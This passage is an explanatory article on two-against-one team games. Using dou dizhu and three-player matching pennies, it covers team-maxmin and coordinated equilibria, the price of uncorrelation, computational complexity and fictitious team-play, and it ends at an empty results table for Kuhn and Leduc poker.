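# Two against one: cooperation and competition in three-player team games

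## What a three-player team game is

Dou dizhu, whose name means "fighting the landlord", is one of the most popular card games in China. One of the three players, the landlord, starts with 20 cards and plays alone. The other two, the peasants, start with 17 cards each and win or lose together. In a three-player team game such as dou dizhu, two players receive the same payoff but choose their moves separately, and the third, the lone player, receives the negative of their combined payoff. Game theorists also call this an "adversarial team game". *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) traces the study of such games to work by von Stengel and Koller in 1997. The paper's examples of team conflict outside card games include machine-learning systems that face several attackers at once and competition between firms.

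In the rules given by *Dou Dizhu (斗地主)* on Pagat, an online card game reference, each player draws 17 cards from a 54-card pack, leaving three on the table. The players then bid 1, 2 or 3 units to be the landlord, and the highest bidder wins the role and takes the three spare cards. Versions differ on whether the landlord shows those cards first; in the one *AlphaDou* (2024) describes, everyone sees them. Suits do not matter, and the cards rank from 3 at the bottom up to ace, then 2, then the two jokers.

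The landlord starts by playing any legal combination, such as a single card, a pair, or a run of five or more. Each player in turn then either passes or beats the last play with a higher combination of the same type and size. After two passes in a row, whoever played last starts again with any legal combination. Four of a kind, called a bomb, beats every ordinary combination, and the pair of jokers, called a rocket, beats even a bomb. The landlord wins by running out of cards first, and the peasants win if either of them does.

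A winning landlord collects the bid from each peasant, and a losing landlord pays the bid to each. Every bomb or rocket doubles the payment. The two peasants always collect or pay the same amount, so a peasant gains as much when their partner runs out of cards first as when they do it themselves. Peasants therefore have reason to help each other shed cards, as in an example from Pagat. The landlord leads three 3s with a 9 attached. The next peasant could beat this with three aces, but passes so that the partner can shed three 5s and a 7. The landlord answers with three kings. The first peasant then plays the aces and leads a low card, a 4, to give the partner a chance to drop another unwanted card.

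The peasants cannot see each other's hands and have no private channel during play. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who built a strong dou dizhu program, write in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that the peasants "cooperate implicitly through their actions".

### The basic terms

In mathematics, a game has a set of *players*, a set of actions for each player, and a rule that assigns each player a number, called a *payoff*, for every combination of actions. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (2025) defines a game this way. If the landlord bids 2 and wins a hand without bombs, the payoffs are +4 for the landlord and −2 for each peasant, which add up to zero. A game is *zero-sum* if the payoffs add up to zero whatever the players do.

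A *strategy* is a rule for choosing actions in every situation the player could face. "Pass if my partner played last, otherwise play the lowest card that wins" is only part of a dou dizhu strategy, because it doesn't specify what to lead.

In a smaller game, a matcher and an evader each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. If the coins match, the evader pays the matcher 1, and otherwise no money changes hands. "Heads" is a complete strategy in this game, and so is "heads with probability 0.7, tails with probability 0.3". The second is a *mixed strategy*, a rule that picks moves at random with stated probabilities. When players mix, they care about the expected payoff, which is the average over many repetitions.

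A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff when the other players' strategies are fixed. Against an evader who shows heads 70% of the time, the matcher's best response is always to show heads, for an expected payoff of 0.7. The evader would then do better to switch to tails, so this pair of strategies is unstable. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no single player gains by changing alone. The coin game has only one, in which both players show heads half the time. The matcher's expected payoff is then 1/2 whichever side it shows, and the evader's expected loss is also 1/2 whichever side it shows, so neither has a reason to change.

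Anagnostides and colleagues define a team game with a single function u. Every member of one side receives u, and every member of the other receives −u. With two players against one, these payoffs do not sum to zero, which can confuse newcomers to the literature. Doubling the lone player's payoff makes the sum zero without changing anyone's choices, because multiplying all of one player's payoffs by the same positive number does not change how that player ranks strategies.

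### The minimax theorem for two players

Suppose the matcher has to announce a strategy before the evader chooses. If the matcher may only name a side, the evader picks the opposite side and the matcher gets 0. If the evader has to announce a side first, the matcher copies it and gets 1. So if nobody randomises, the order of announcement determines the matcher's payoff.

Mixed strategies close this gap. Suppose the matcher announces that it will show heads with probability p. The evader then expects to lose p by showing heads and 1 − p by showing tails, and will choose the smaller loss. The matcher maximizes that smaller loss by setting p = 1/2, which secures an expected payoff of 1/2. If the evader instead announces first that it will show heads with probability q, the matcher can get the larger of q and 1 − q, which the evader minimizes by setting q = 1/2. The expected payoff is again 1/2,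 so neither player is worse off for announcing first.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the same is true of every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. Write u(x, y) for the first player's expected payoff when the first player uses mixed strategy x and the second uses y. The minimax theorem is then

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) \;=\; \min_y \max_x u(x,y).$$

On the left, the first player commits to a strategy and the second answers with a best response; on the right, the second player commits first. The common number is the *value* of the game. The two orders give the same value even when heads and tails pay differently. If a match on heads pays 2 and a match on tails still pays 1, each player should show heads one time in three, and the matcher gets 2/3 on average whichever player commits first.

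By the theorem, each player has a strategy that secures the value of the game against any opponent, however clever or well informed. A player who wants only that much does not need to know the opponent's habits. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds such a strategy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows only moderately with the size of the game.

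The theorem can fail when a third player is added. A single player can blend two plans, for example by following each half the time, but two teammates who randomise separately cannot blend their *joint* plans this way. If they want to show either both heads or both tails, and each flips a private coin to choose, they will fail to match half the time. The two sides of the formula may then differ, as Farina (2021) proves in *Correlated strategies and team coordination* with a game of three coins. Nash equilibria also become harder to compute. Anagnostides and colleagues report that finding one with two players against one is complete for a class of problems known as CLS, so a fast general method for these games would give a fast method for every problem in the class.

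### Teams, alliances and coincidence

A *fixed team* is a partnership that the rules set before play. In dou dizhu the auction decides who is on which side, and nobody can change sides once play begins. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) gives the usual formal condition that members of a team have identical payoffs and the two teams' total payoffs sum to zero. So neither peasant can gain by betraying the other, though they will often misread each other.

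Many real partnerships fail this condition. An *alliance* is a partnership that players with separate payoffs choose to form and may leave. In a board game of conquest with a single winner, for example, the two weaker players might agree to stop fighting each other and attack the leader. Each has a reason to break the agreement once the leader is weak enough, and each knows this about the other, so choosing a partner and deciding when to betray them become part of the game. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* covers a case between these two. It treats the sum of the members' payoffs as the team's payoff, which allows teammates to receive different payoffs from the same result.

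Two players can also hurt the same opponent without cooperating. Suppose two bakers on one street each cut their prices to fill their own shops, and a third baker loses customers to both. Neither cut prices to help the other, and each would be pleased to see the other close, but the third baker's accounts might look the same as if the two had made a pact. Results alone, such as +1, +1 and −2, do not show whether the two players were a team, formed an alliance, or hurt the third by coincidence. To tell these cases apart, one has to know how the payoffs depend on each player's moves and what each player would have done if the other had behaved differently.

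### Three levels of contact within a team

Even in a fixed team with perfectly shared interests, how much the members can do together depends on when they can communicate. Farina distinguishes three levels for a team of two against a third player.

If the partners can talk privately throughout play, they are in effect one player, and everything known about two-player games applies. In dou dizhu this would give the two peasants an enormous advantage. They hold 34 of the 54 cards between them, so by telling each other their hands they could work out all 20 of the landlord's cards before the first lead.

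Partners who can agree on tactics before play but cannot talk during it are in a weaker position. They can plan what to do in various situations, and can even pick one of several joint plans at random, but once play begins they learn about each other only from moves that everybody sees. Bridge partners are in this position and, according to Farina, so are poker players who secretly collude.

Partners who have no contact must each choose and randomise alone. Two strangers whom an app has just paired as peasants are nearly in this position, although they may share habits from earlier games.

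Each level has its own name for the best result that the team can guarantee, and Farina compares them as follows.

| Contact between partners | Name of the team's best guarantee | Team's payoff | Minimax theorem | Difficulty of computing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private talk during play | Team Nash equilibrium | highest | holds | polynomial time |
| Agreement before play only | Coordinated team-maxmin equilibrium (TMECor) | in between | holds | sometimes hard |
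| None | Team-maxmin equilibrium (TME) | lowest | can fail | very hard |

More communication never lowers the payoff a team can guarantee, because partners can ignore what they hear. In some games it doesn't raise the guarantee either, and the three payoffs are equal. Perhaps more surprisingly, the last column shows that the mathematical problem is hardest for the team with the fewest ways to coordinate.

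### Reinforcement learning and self-play

Nobody can work out perfect play for a game as large as dou dizhu, which has more than 3 × 10²⁴ possible deals, so researchers train programs to play it well. In *reinforcement learning*, a program, usually called an agent, acts, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards, without needing to be shown correct moves. Zha, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *DouZero*, trained one set of agents whose only reward was +1 for winning a game or −1 for losing it. After each game, the training program credited that reward to every play the agent had made, and a neural network learned to predict the average result of a candidate play from the visible cards. The agent made the play with the highest prediction, except for an occasional random one to keep it trying alternatives.

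The agent also needs other players to train with. In *self-play*, agents improve by playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves. Zha and colleagues trained three networks together from scratch, one for each seat, without human games to imitate. Both peasants receive +1 when either goes out, so a peasant earns as much by passing to let its partner finish as by finishing itself, and teamwork can emerge without being programmed. Self-play remains the leading method. In November 2026, *Field-Time Transformers* (Fan and Farina, 2026) reported a self-play agent that beat the previous strongest dou dizhu program, by Sokota and colleagues.

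### Three-player matching pennies

Dou dizhu is too big for anyone to see exactly where a team's advantage comes from. The standard small example is the game of three coins that Farina uses. Two teammates and a lone player each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, and then all three reveal their coins. If all three match, the team scores 1 and the lone player loses 1. Otherwise everyone gets 0. If the teammates show heads with probabilities x and y, and the lone player with probability z, all choosing independently, the team's expected score is

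$$xyz + (1-x)(1-y)(1-z).$$

The teammates want to agree with each other and with the lone player, who wants only to be the odd one out.

Nash equilibrium is a poor guide to what this team can achieve. Suppose both teammates show heads and the lone player shows tails, so the team scores 0. If one teammate switches to tails, the coins still do not all match and the score stays at 0. The lone player is already doing as well as possible. No player gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the teammates would score 1 if they switched together. Research on team games therefore usually starts by asking how much the pair can guarantee itself when the lone player knows the pair's strategy, but not how the coins will fall, and plays a best response.

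## What a team loses when its members randomise separately

Suppose each teammate in the three-coin game shows heads 60% of the time, and the lone player knows this. All three coins match with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if the lone player shows heads, and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 if it shows tails. The lone player will show tails, so this pair of strategies guarantees the team 0.16.

Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, looked for the pair of strategies with the highest guarantee of this kind. Write x and y for the two teammates' mixed strategies, z for the lone player's, and u(x, y, z) for the team's expected payoff. The best guarantee is then

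$$\max_{x,\,y}\ \min_{z}\ u(x,y,z).$$

A *team-maxmin equilibrium* (TME) consists of a pair (x, y) that reaches this maximum and a strategy z for the lone player, such that no player gains by changing only their own strategy.

The formula picks x and y together because teammates can choose their mixed strategies jointly. *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) describes this setting, in which each teammate must then draw an action independently. For example, teammates can agree that each will show heads 60% of the time, but they cannot coordinate their draws so that both show the same side.

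### Why it is the team's best Nash equilibrium

In every Nash equilibrium, the lone player plays a best response to the two teammates, so the team receives exactly what its pair of strategies guarantees. No pair guarantees more than the one in a TME, so no Nash equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff than a TME does. Iimura (2024), in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, gives this argument in a few lines.

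Showing that the best pair belongs to a Nash equilibrium is harder. The lone player often has several best responses, and some of them would give a teammate a reason to switch. For example, if both teammates flip fair coins, the lone player loses 1/4 on average whatever it does. But if it always shows heads, each teammate would do better to show heads too. The lone player must also flip a fair coin for neither teammate to gain by switching.

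Von Stengel and Koller proved that a balancing strategy of this sort always exists. Iimura's version of the proof, in outline, uses a modified game in which one person controls both teammates. That person's payoff is the sum of what the team would get if only the first teammate deviated from the team's best pair and what it would get if only the second did. This is an ordinary two-player zero-sum game, so the minimax theorem applies.

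If the controller can't improve on the best pair in the modified game, the lone player's optimal strategy in that game is the balancing strategy. To see that the controller can't, suppose it could. Then each teammate in the real game could move a small share ε of its probability towards the improved strategy. The team would gain an amount proportional to ε, while the effect of both teammates changing at once would be proportional to ε², which is much smaller when ε is small. This would raise the team's guarantee, a contradiction because the guarantee was already as high as possible.

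### Solving the three-coin game

If the teammates show heads with probabilities x and y, the lone player loses xy by showing heads and (1 − x)(1 − y) by showing tails. It will choose the smaller loss, so the team wants to make that loss as large as possible.

Heads and tails play the same role in the game, so Farina assumes that x + y is at most 1, swapping the names of the two sides if it isn't. Then y is at most 1 − x, so xy is at most x(1 − x), which peaks at 1/4 when x = 1/2. No pair of separate strategies can therefore guarantee more than 1/4, and two fair coins guarantee exactly that.

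Now suppose the teammates both copy one hidden coin flip, perhaps by drawing a joint plan before play. They show two heads or two tails, each half the time. The lone player matches them half the time whatever it shows, so the team's guarantee rises to 1/2. It can't rise further, because a lone player who flips a fair coin will match any pair of coins at most half the time.

Each teammate shows heads half the time whether or not the pair coordinates, so someone who watched only one of them could not tell the difference. Separate coins do worse only because they disagree in half the rounds, and in those rounds the team scores nothing whatever the lone player does.

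### What changes if the lone player commits first

Let the lone player announce that it will show heads with probability z. The teammates can now both show heads and score z, or both show tails and score 1 − z. The better of these is always at least 1/2. The lone player does best to announce z = 1/2, which holds the team to exactly 1/2, even though the teammates still have no shared coin to copy. So

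$$\max_{x,y}\min_z u = \tfrac14 \qquad\text{but}\qquad \min_z\max_{x,y} u = \tfrac12.$$

With two players the minimax theorem makes these numbers equal. Here they differ by 1/4, and the team is better off if the lone player has to commit first.

Schulman and Vazirani (2017), in *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*, interpret such a gap as the benefit of committing last. A side that already knows the other's strategy doesn't need to be unpredictable, so it can answer with definite actions. Two separate players can carry out a plan like "we both show heads" as easily as one player could. But if the team has to commit first, the teammates need to be unpredictable to the lone player and predictable to each other, which they can't manage by flipping separate coins.

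The second number, 1/2, is also what the team could guarantee with a shared coin. When the lone player commits first, the team can reply with a definite pair of actions, as a single opponent would. By the minimax theorem, a single opponent who could randomise over pairs in any way could guarantee the same 1/2 even when it commits first. In a game of two against one, the gap between the two numbers is therefore exactly what the team loses by randomising separately.

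Schulman and Vazirani call this loss the team's "defensive gap". They studied games between two teams of equal size, where the total gap is the sum of the two teams' gaps. With payoffs between −1 and 1 and two options per player, the largest possible total for teams of k members is 2(1 − 2^(1−k)), which is 1 for pairs and 1.875 for teams of five. Payoffs in this range can differ by at most 2, so for big teams the order of commitment can change the payoff by almost the full range.

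The gap also makes a TME less secure for the lone player than a two-player equilibrium would be. In the TME of the coin game, all three players flip fair coins and the lone player loses 1/4 on average. If the teammates both switched to heads together, they would score 1/2 on average against the lone player's fair coin, but a lone player who noticed would switch to tails and hold them to 0. The team can guarantee itself an average of 1/4, and the lone player can limit its average loss to 1/2. Where the result falls between these values depends on what the players learn about one another's strategies.

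### More options, and the price of uncorrelation

Now suppose each player has a dial with m settings instead of a coin. The team scores 1 if all three players choose the same setting, and 0 otherwise. Basilico and colleagues use this game to show how large the loss from separate randomising can become.

A team with a shared random draw picks one setting at random and both members use it, which guarantees 1/m. If the members randomise separately, each should choose all m settings equally often, and the guarantee falls to 1/m². They can't do better than this. Let x_a and y_a be the probabilities with which they choose setting a. The square root of x_a y_a is at most the average of x_a and y_a, and those averages add up to 1 over all the settings. So for at least one setting the square root is at most 1/m, and the probability that both members choose that setting is at most 1/m². The lone player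 will choose that setting.

| Settings | Separate draws | Shared draw | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.333 | 3 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.09 |

Basilico and colleagues call the ratio the *price of uncorrelation*. They prove that it is at most m^(n−2) in a game with n players, including the lone player, where each player has m actions and payoffs lie between 0 and 1. For two against one, this bound is m, and the dial game reaches it.

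Their proof turns any coordinated plan into separate strategies. The first teammate plays each action with the same overall probability as in the plan. The second plays every action that the plan ever gives it with equal probability. If the plan uses a pair of actions with probability p, the first teammate now plays its half of the pair with probability at least p, and the second plays the other half with probability at least 1/m, so the pair comes up with probability at least p/m. No payoff is negative, so the other pairs that can now come up don't hurt the team. The team therefore keeps at least 1/m of its coordinated payoff, whatever the lone player does.

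In a lopsided coin game, three heads pay the team 1 and three tails pay it 2. The best coordinated plan is to show two heads with probability 2/3 and two tails with probability 1/3, which guarantees the team an average of 2/3. Under the recipe, the first teammate shows heads with probability 2/3 and the second flips a fair coin. The lone player then loses an average of 1/3 by showing either heads (2/3 × 1/2 × 1) or tails (1/3 × 1/2 × 2). The most the teammates can guarantee when randomising separately is only slightly higher, at about 0.343, with each showing heads about 59% of the time.

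A large ratio between the team's coordinated and separate guarantees does not always mean a large loss. In the table, the ratio rises with the number of settings while the difference shrinks, because even a coordinated team scores little with ten settings. The ratio also depends on where the payoff scale has its zero. If the team in the three-coin game received an extra 1 just for taking part, its guarantees would be 1.25 and 1.5. The ratio would fall from 2 to 1.2, although the team would still lose 1/4 by randomising separately. Schulman and Vazirani avoid this problem by measuring differences.

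At the other extreme, the price is 1 whenever one pair of actions is best for the team whatever the opponent does, since the team then has no need to randomise. Typical games may be closer to this end. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 random games for each of many sizes, with payoffs between 0 and 1, and compared the team's two guarantees. In three-player games with many actions, the average ratio levelled off at about 1.15, a loss they found surprisingly small.

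The payoff scale may be part of the explanation. If payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a pair that mixes over many actions will get about 1/2 without any planning, so coordination can't do much more than double it. Random payoffs also rarely make a team's success depend on an exact match, as the dial game does. In one of the more structured families of games tested, based on firms competing on price, coordination seemed to matter more as the number of actions grew.

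### Equilibria that are worse still

The analysis so far assumes that the teammates use the best pair of separate strategies, but they may not find it. As the first section showed, the three-coin game has a Nash equilibrium in which both teammates show heads, the lone player shows tails, and the team scores 0.

Basilico and colleagues give an example of this kind in their appendix, with three players, two actions each and payoffs of 0 or 1. The team gets 1/4 in the TME, where every player mixes equally between the two actions, but 0 in the worst Nash equilibrium. The ratio is infinite, so it has no general bound, unlike the price of uncorrelation. Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem, because all their Nash equilibria give the same payoffs.

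This matters when each agent learns alone, by trying something different and keeping it if the reward goes up. If the teammates have settled on heads and the lone player on tails, neither teammate's reward changes when it tries tails alone, so neither can learn from these trials that switching together would raise their reward. If training stops changing anyone's behaviour, that shows at most that no agent can improve alone, not that the team is playing well.

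The agents could still escape through random experimentation. The first teammate is scoring 0 anyway, so it loses nothing by showing tails half the time, though the rewards give it no incentive to start. If it happens to drift that way, its partner can earn 1/2 by switching to tails, at least until the lone player responds.

A method that Basilico and colleagues tested for computing a TME has the same weakness. It holds one teammate's strategy fixed, finds the other's best strategy against a lone player who responds optimally, and repeats with whichever teammate can raise the team's guaranteed payoff more. If each teammate starts by playing one action with certainty, the method can stay at a guaranteed payoff of 0 in a game where the team could guarantee 1/4.

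Starting from equal mixing is safer but can also fail. In one version of the dial game, the lone player has no choice to make and the team scores 1 whenever its two members match. If both mix equally over m settings, they match with probability 1/m. Neither can improve on that alone, because every setting is equally likely to match the partner's, but they would score 1 every time if both always chose the same setting.

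These are worst cases. On the random three-player games, the same method came very close to the best solutions found by any method tried. It restarted repeatedly from different random strategies, which gave it several chances to avoid the traps.

### How hard the solutions are to compute

To find a TME, a computer has to choose the teammates' probabilities to maximise v, the team's lowest expected payoff across the lone player's actions. These expected payoffs contain products such as x_a y_b, the probability that the first teammate plays a and the second plays b.

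A team with a shared random draw can assign a probability to each pair of actions directly, so linear programming solves the problem quickly. When the members randomise separately, the probability of each pair is the product of their individual probabilities, and a compromise between two good solutions can be worse than either. For example, two players who need to match always succeed if both choose heads or both choose tails, but only half the time if each flips a fair coin. A program that improves its answer in small steps may therefore stop at a solution far from the best.

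The exact value can also be a number that cannot be written as a fraction, even when every payoff is a whole number. In the lopsided coin game, it is 6 − 4√2, or about 0.343. Hansen, Hansen and colleagues (2008), in *Approximability and Parameterized Complexity of Minmax Values*, worked out when this can happen. They studied the problem from the lone player's side, as the lowest payoff to which the other two can hold that player.

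If the lone player has two actions and the team's payoff is always 0 or 1, the TME value can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 1, and a program can find it in time proportional to the size of the payoff table. The value is 1 if some pair of team actions always wins, and 0 if the lone player has an action that always defeats the team. It is 1/2 if one teammate can stick to a single action while the other plays matching pennies against the lone player. In all remaining cases the value is 1/4, because the teammates have to agree on which of the lone player's actions to target, as in the three-coin game. With a third action for the lone player, or a third possible payoff, the value can be irrational.

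Hansen and colleagues also show that if the lone player has k actions, neither teammate needs to mix more than k of its own. Once one teammate's strategy is fixed, the other is playing a two-player zero-sum game against the lone player, and this limit was already known for such games. A program can therefore go through every set of at most k actions for each teammate, which takes polynomial time when k is fixed.

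When all three players have many actions, even a close approximation is NP-hard to compute, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, and nobody has found such a method. Hansen and colleagues prove this hardness even when all payoffs are 0 or 1, for any error that shrinks as a fixed power of the number of actions, however small the power.

They found a better method for cases where the allowed error is fixed and fairly large. Each teammate can come close to its best strategy by choosing with equal probability from a short list of actions, which may include repeats, so a program can try every pair of lists. The running time grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The method is still of little practical use because, by Basilico and colleagues' count, the program would have to check more than 2⁸⁷ combinations for a team with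 ten actions per member and an allowed error of 0.1.

Finding an exact answer is even harder. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of hard problems, includes the problem of deciding whether two players can hold a third to a payoff of at most 0. Hansen proved that this is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

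General-purpose software can still handle games of moderate size. Given an hour per game, the optimisation program that Basilico and colleagues used found the optimum in nearly all their random three-player games with up to 15 actions per player. For games with up to 130 actions per player, it found strategies worth on average at least 70% of the upper bound it had computed for the TME value.

An approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing strategy alone, is easier to find than a TME. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for finding one. The method first adjusts the team's strategies in small steps until further steps no longer noticeably raise the team's guarantee. It then uses linear programming to find a strategy for the lone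 player that completes the equilibrium. The running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε, so each extra decimal place of accuracy multiplies the running time.

However, small steps can end at a bad equilibrium. If both teammates always show heads in the three-coin game and each then moves a small probability δ to tails, the guarantee rises from 0 only to δ², which is 0.0001 when δ is 0.01. The slope at the starting point is zero, so a program that relies on it does not move.

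The 2023 paper also settled how hard it is to solve the problem to very high accuracy, at least for large teams. It showed that the problem belongs to CLS (continuous local search), a class of problems about finding points that no small step can improve. Babichenko and Rubinstein had already shown that the problem is as hard as any in that class when the team has many members. These results left open whether the problem is easier for small teams.

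*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) showed that they are not, by proving the two-against-one result mentioned in the first section. The proof starts from a problem already known to be this hard, in which two players with identical payoffs must find an equilibrium where both use the same mixed strategy. It then adds a lone player who punishes any difference between the teammates' strategies. This forces the two to play alike without otherwise disturbing the game, so a fast method for two against one would also solve the original problem quickly. The same paper constructs a two-against-one game whose only Nash equilibrium involves irrational probabilities.

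Adding a second player to the opposing side makes equilibria harder to find. Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) prove that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium in two-against-two games is as hard as in games with no team structure. This is true even at moderate accuracy, where the two-stage method works well for two-against-one games.

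## Agreeing on a joint plan before play

Suppose two players in a three-player poker game share their winnings. Before the game, they fill a box with envelopes. Each envelope holds two sheets, one for each partner, and each sheet lists a move for every situation that partner could face. Just before the deal, the partners draw an envelope at random, out of the third player's sight. Each takes their sheet and follows it, and they say nothing to each other until the hand is over.

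The two sheets in an envelope make up a *joint plan*. Write μ(a, b) for the probability of drawing the envelope with sheets a and b, y for the lone player's mixed strategy, and u(a, b, y) for the team's expected payoff. The best guarantee from such a box is

$$\max_{\mu}\ \min_{y}\ \sum_{a,b}\mu(a,b)\,u(a,b,y).$$

A *coordinated team-maxmin equilibrium* (TMECor) consists of probabilities μ that achieve this maximum and a strategy for the lone player that prevents the team from getting more. The lone player may know every sheet in the box and the chance of drawing each envelope, but not which envelope the partners drew. The team's payoff is now a weighted average over envelopes, as if one person were choosing among them at random, so the minimax theorem applies again. In the three-coin game, a box with one "both heads" envelope and one "both tails" envelope raises the team's guaranteed payoff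 from 1/4 to 1/2.

*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2018) defined this equilibrium for games with several moves, where a sheet has to give a choice for every situation the player could face, not just for one coin. In the smallest poker game discussed below, a player can face 12 situations with two options in each. That allows 2¹², or 4,096, sheets per partner and almost 17 million envelopes. Adding one card to the deck raises the number of envelopes above 4 billion.

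But the team can leave most of them out of the box. Celli and Gatti proved that some optimal box contains no more envelopes than the lone player has *sequences*, meaning possible records of its own decisions up to some point in the game. In the smallest poker game, the lone player has 25 sequences.

### A clock in place of a meeting

The partners can prepare for many games at a single meeting. For each game, they need a random signal that both of them see and the lone player does not. They could, for example, flip a coin for every minute of the coming year and each keep a copy of the results. If a game starts at 8:41 in the evening, both look up the result for that minute and take the corresponding envelope.

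The lone player can read the clock too, but does not have the list. A simple rule such as "heads in even minutes, tails in odd ones" would be unsafe, because a lone player who knew it could predict both coins and hold the team to 0. The partners should also use each entry only once, because their moves in one game may reveal which envelope they drew. Two copies of a computer program could do the same by using a secret number and a clock to calculate the same unpredictable choices.

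### One player with a bad memory

A team that draws joint plans resembles a single player who makes the decisions for both partners but forgets things. This player knows the first teammate's cards when deciding for that teammate, but must forget them when deciding for the second, who never saw them. Game theorists say such a player has *imperfect recall*. A player with perfect recall remembers everything they have seen and done.

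The mathematician Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that a player with perfect recall gains nothing by choosing a complete plan at random before play. The player can do just as well with a *behavioural strategy*, which means randomising separately at each decision. A poker player who wants to bluff in a third of hands can wait until each chance to bluff and then decide at random. In the smallest poker game, a behavioural strategy needs only 12 probabilities, while a mixture of complete plans could need 4,096. Fast methods for solving two-player games depend on this reduction.

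Kuhn's result fails for a forgetful player. For example, a player might have to show one coin in the morning and another in the evening, and want them to match, but forget by evening which side they showed in the morning. If they flip a fair coin each time, they will fail half the time, just like two teammates flipping separate coins. But if they choose at random the night before between "heads both times" and "tails both times" and write the choice down, the coins will always match and the side shown will still be random. No pair of separate probabilities for morning and evening can achieve both.

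In 2018, Farina, Celli and colleagues showed in *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games* that the results a team can produce with joint draws are exactly the weighted averages of those it can produce by randomising separately. A compromise between two solutions is therefore never worse than both of them, which removes one of the main difficulties in computing a TME.

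Planning solves only part of the team's memory problem, because the second teammate learns what the first will do but not what the first has seen. In an example from Celli and Gatti, the lone player secretly chooses one of m doors. One teammate, the spy, sees which door but has no choice of moves, and the team wins if the other teammate chooses the same door. If the two can talk during play, they always win. If they can only plan beforehand, the spy's partner has to guess, and they win with probability 1/m, the same as with no planning. If the spy could choose between visible moves, the two could agree beforehand to use those moves as private signals.

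### Fictitious team-play

Farina and colleagues also devised a method, *fictitious team-play*, for computing the probabilities. It adapts fictitious play, a 1951 method in which each of two players repeatedly finds a best response to the average of the other's past strategies. In a two-player zero-sum game, the averages approach an equilibrium even if the individual responses never converge.

Using this for a team requires a way around the bad memory. Suppose the first teammate's whole sheet is fixed and the second teammate knows it. Nobody is still choosing the first teammate's moves, so they work like the shuffle of the cards. Only the second teammate and the lone player have decisions left, and both have perfect recall. The original game is therefore equivalent to a larger two-player game, in which the team secretly chooses a sheet for the first teammate and the remaining two players then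 play.

Writing out the larger game would require a separate branch for every possible sheet. Fictitious team-play avoids this by adding sheets one at a time. In each round, it finds the joint plan that does best against the lone player's average strategy so far and adds it to the team's record. It then finds the lone player's best response to that record and adds the response to their average strategy. All rounds count equally.

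The three-coin game shows how this works. Let the lone player start with a fair coin, and let ties go to heads.

| Round | New joint plan | Share of "both heads" in the record | Team's guarantee | Lone player's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | both heads | 1 | 0 | tails |
| 2 | both tails | 1/2 | 1/2 | heads |
| 3 | both heads | 2/3 | 1/3 | tails |
| 4 | both tails | 1/2 | 1/2 | heads |
| 5 | both heads | 3/5 | 2/5 | tails |

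The players never stop switching, but the swings in the record shrink and the guarantee settles at 1/2. The record must store the teammates' moves as pairs. If it stored only how often each teammate showed heads, they would end up flipping separate coins, and their guarantee would fall back to 1/4.

In a larger game, the record lists sheets for the first teammate, each with a probability and a matching strategy for the second teammate. The user can stop the method at any time and play from the current record.

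### Why the team's best response is hard to find

A program can easily find the lone player's best response by working backwards from the end of the game, because the lone player has perfect recall and the team's strategy is fixed. Finding the team's best response is NP-hard, even when the lone player's strategy is fixed and the teammates want the same thing.

A quiz based on a standard NP-complete problem shows why. The problem is to decide, given a long list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", whether some assignment of true and false to the letters satisfies every condition. In the quiz, a quizmaster picks a condition at random, and then one of its three letters. The first teammate sees the condition and has to give its three letters values that satisfy it. The second sees only the chosen letter and gives it a value. They win if their values for that letter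 agree.

The second teammate's sheet is a complete assignment of one value to each letter. The team can win every time exactly when some assignment satisfies all the conditions, so finding the best pair of sheets is at least as hard as that NP-complete problem. The lone player makes no decisions in this quiz, so the difficulty comes entirely from the need for two people with different information to give consistent answers. According to *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, the problem stays NP-hard even if the program may miss the optimum by some fixed amount.

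This is why the first section listed coordinated play as only "sometimes hard" to compute. It is hard when teammates act on different private information, which they do not have in the coin game.

In practice, Farina and colleagues ran the search with general-purpose optimisation software. They limited it to 15 seconds per round and used the best joint plan it had found by then.

### Kuhn and Leduc poker

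They tested the method on two simplified poker games. In three-player Kuhn poker, every player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card from a deck in which each rank appears once. The players take turns checking or betting one more chip. Once somebody bets, the other two must each match the bet or fold, and the remaining player with the highest card wins the pot.

Leduc poker has three cards of each rank and two rounds of betting, with bets of two chips in the first round and four in the second. Between the rounds, the dealer turns up a shared card. A player whose private card matches the shared card wins. Otherwise, the highest private card wins.

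The table gives the team's combined winnings in chips per hand against a lone player who plays a best response. The 2018 figures are the winnings that the strategies from fictitious team-play guarantee. The exact figures come from *Connecting Optimal Ex-Ante Collusion in Teams to Extensive-Form Correlation* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2021).

| Game | Result | Lone player acts first | Lone player acts second | Lone player acts third |
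|---|---|---|---|---|
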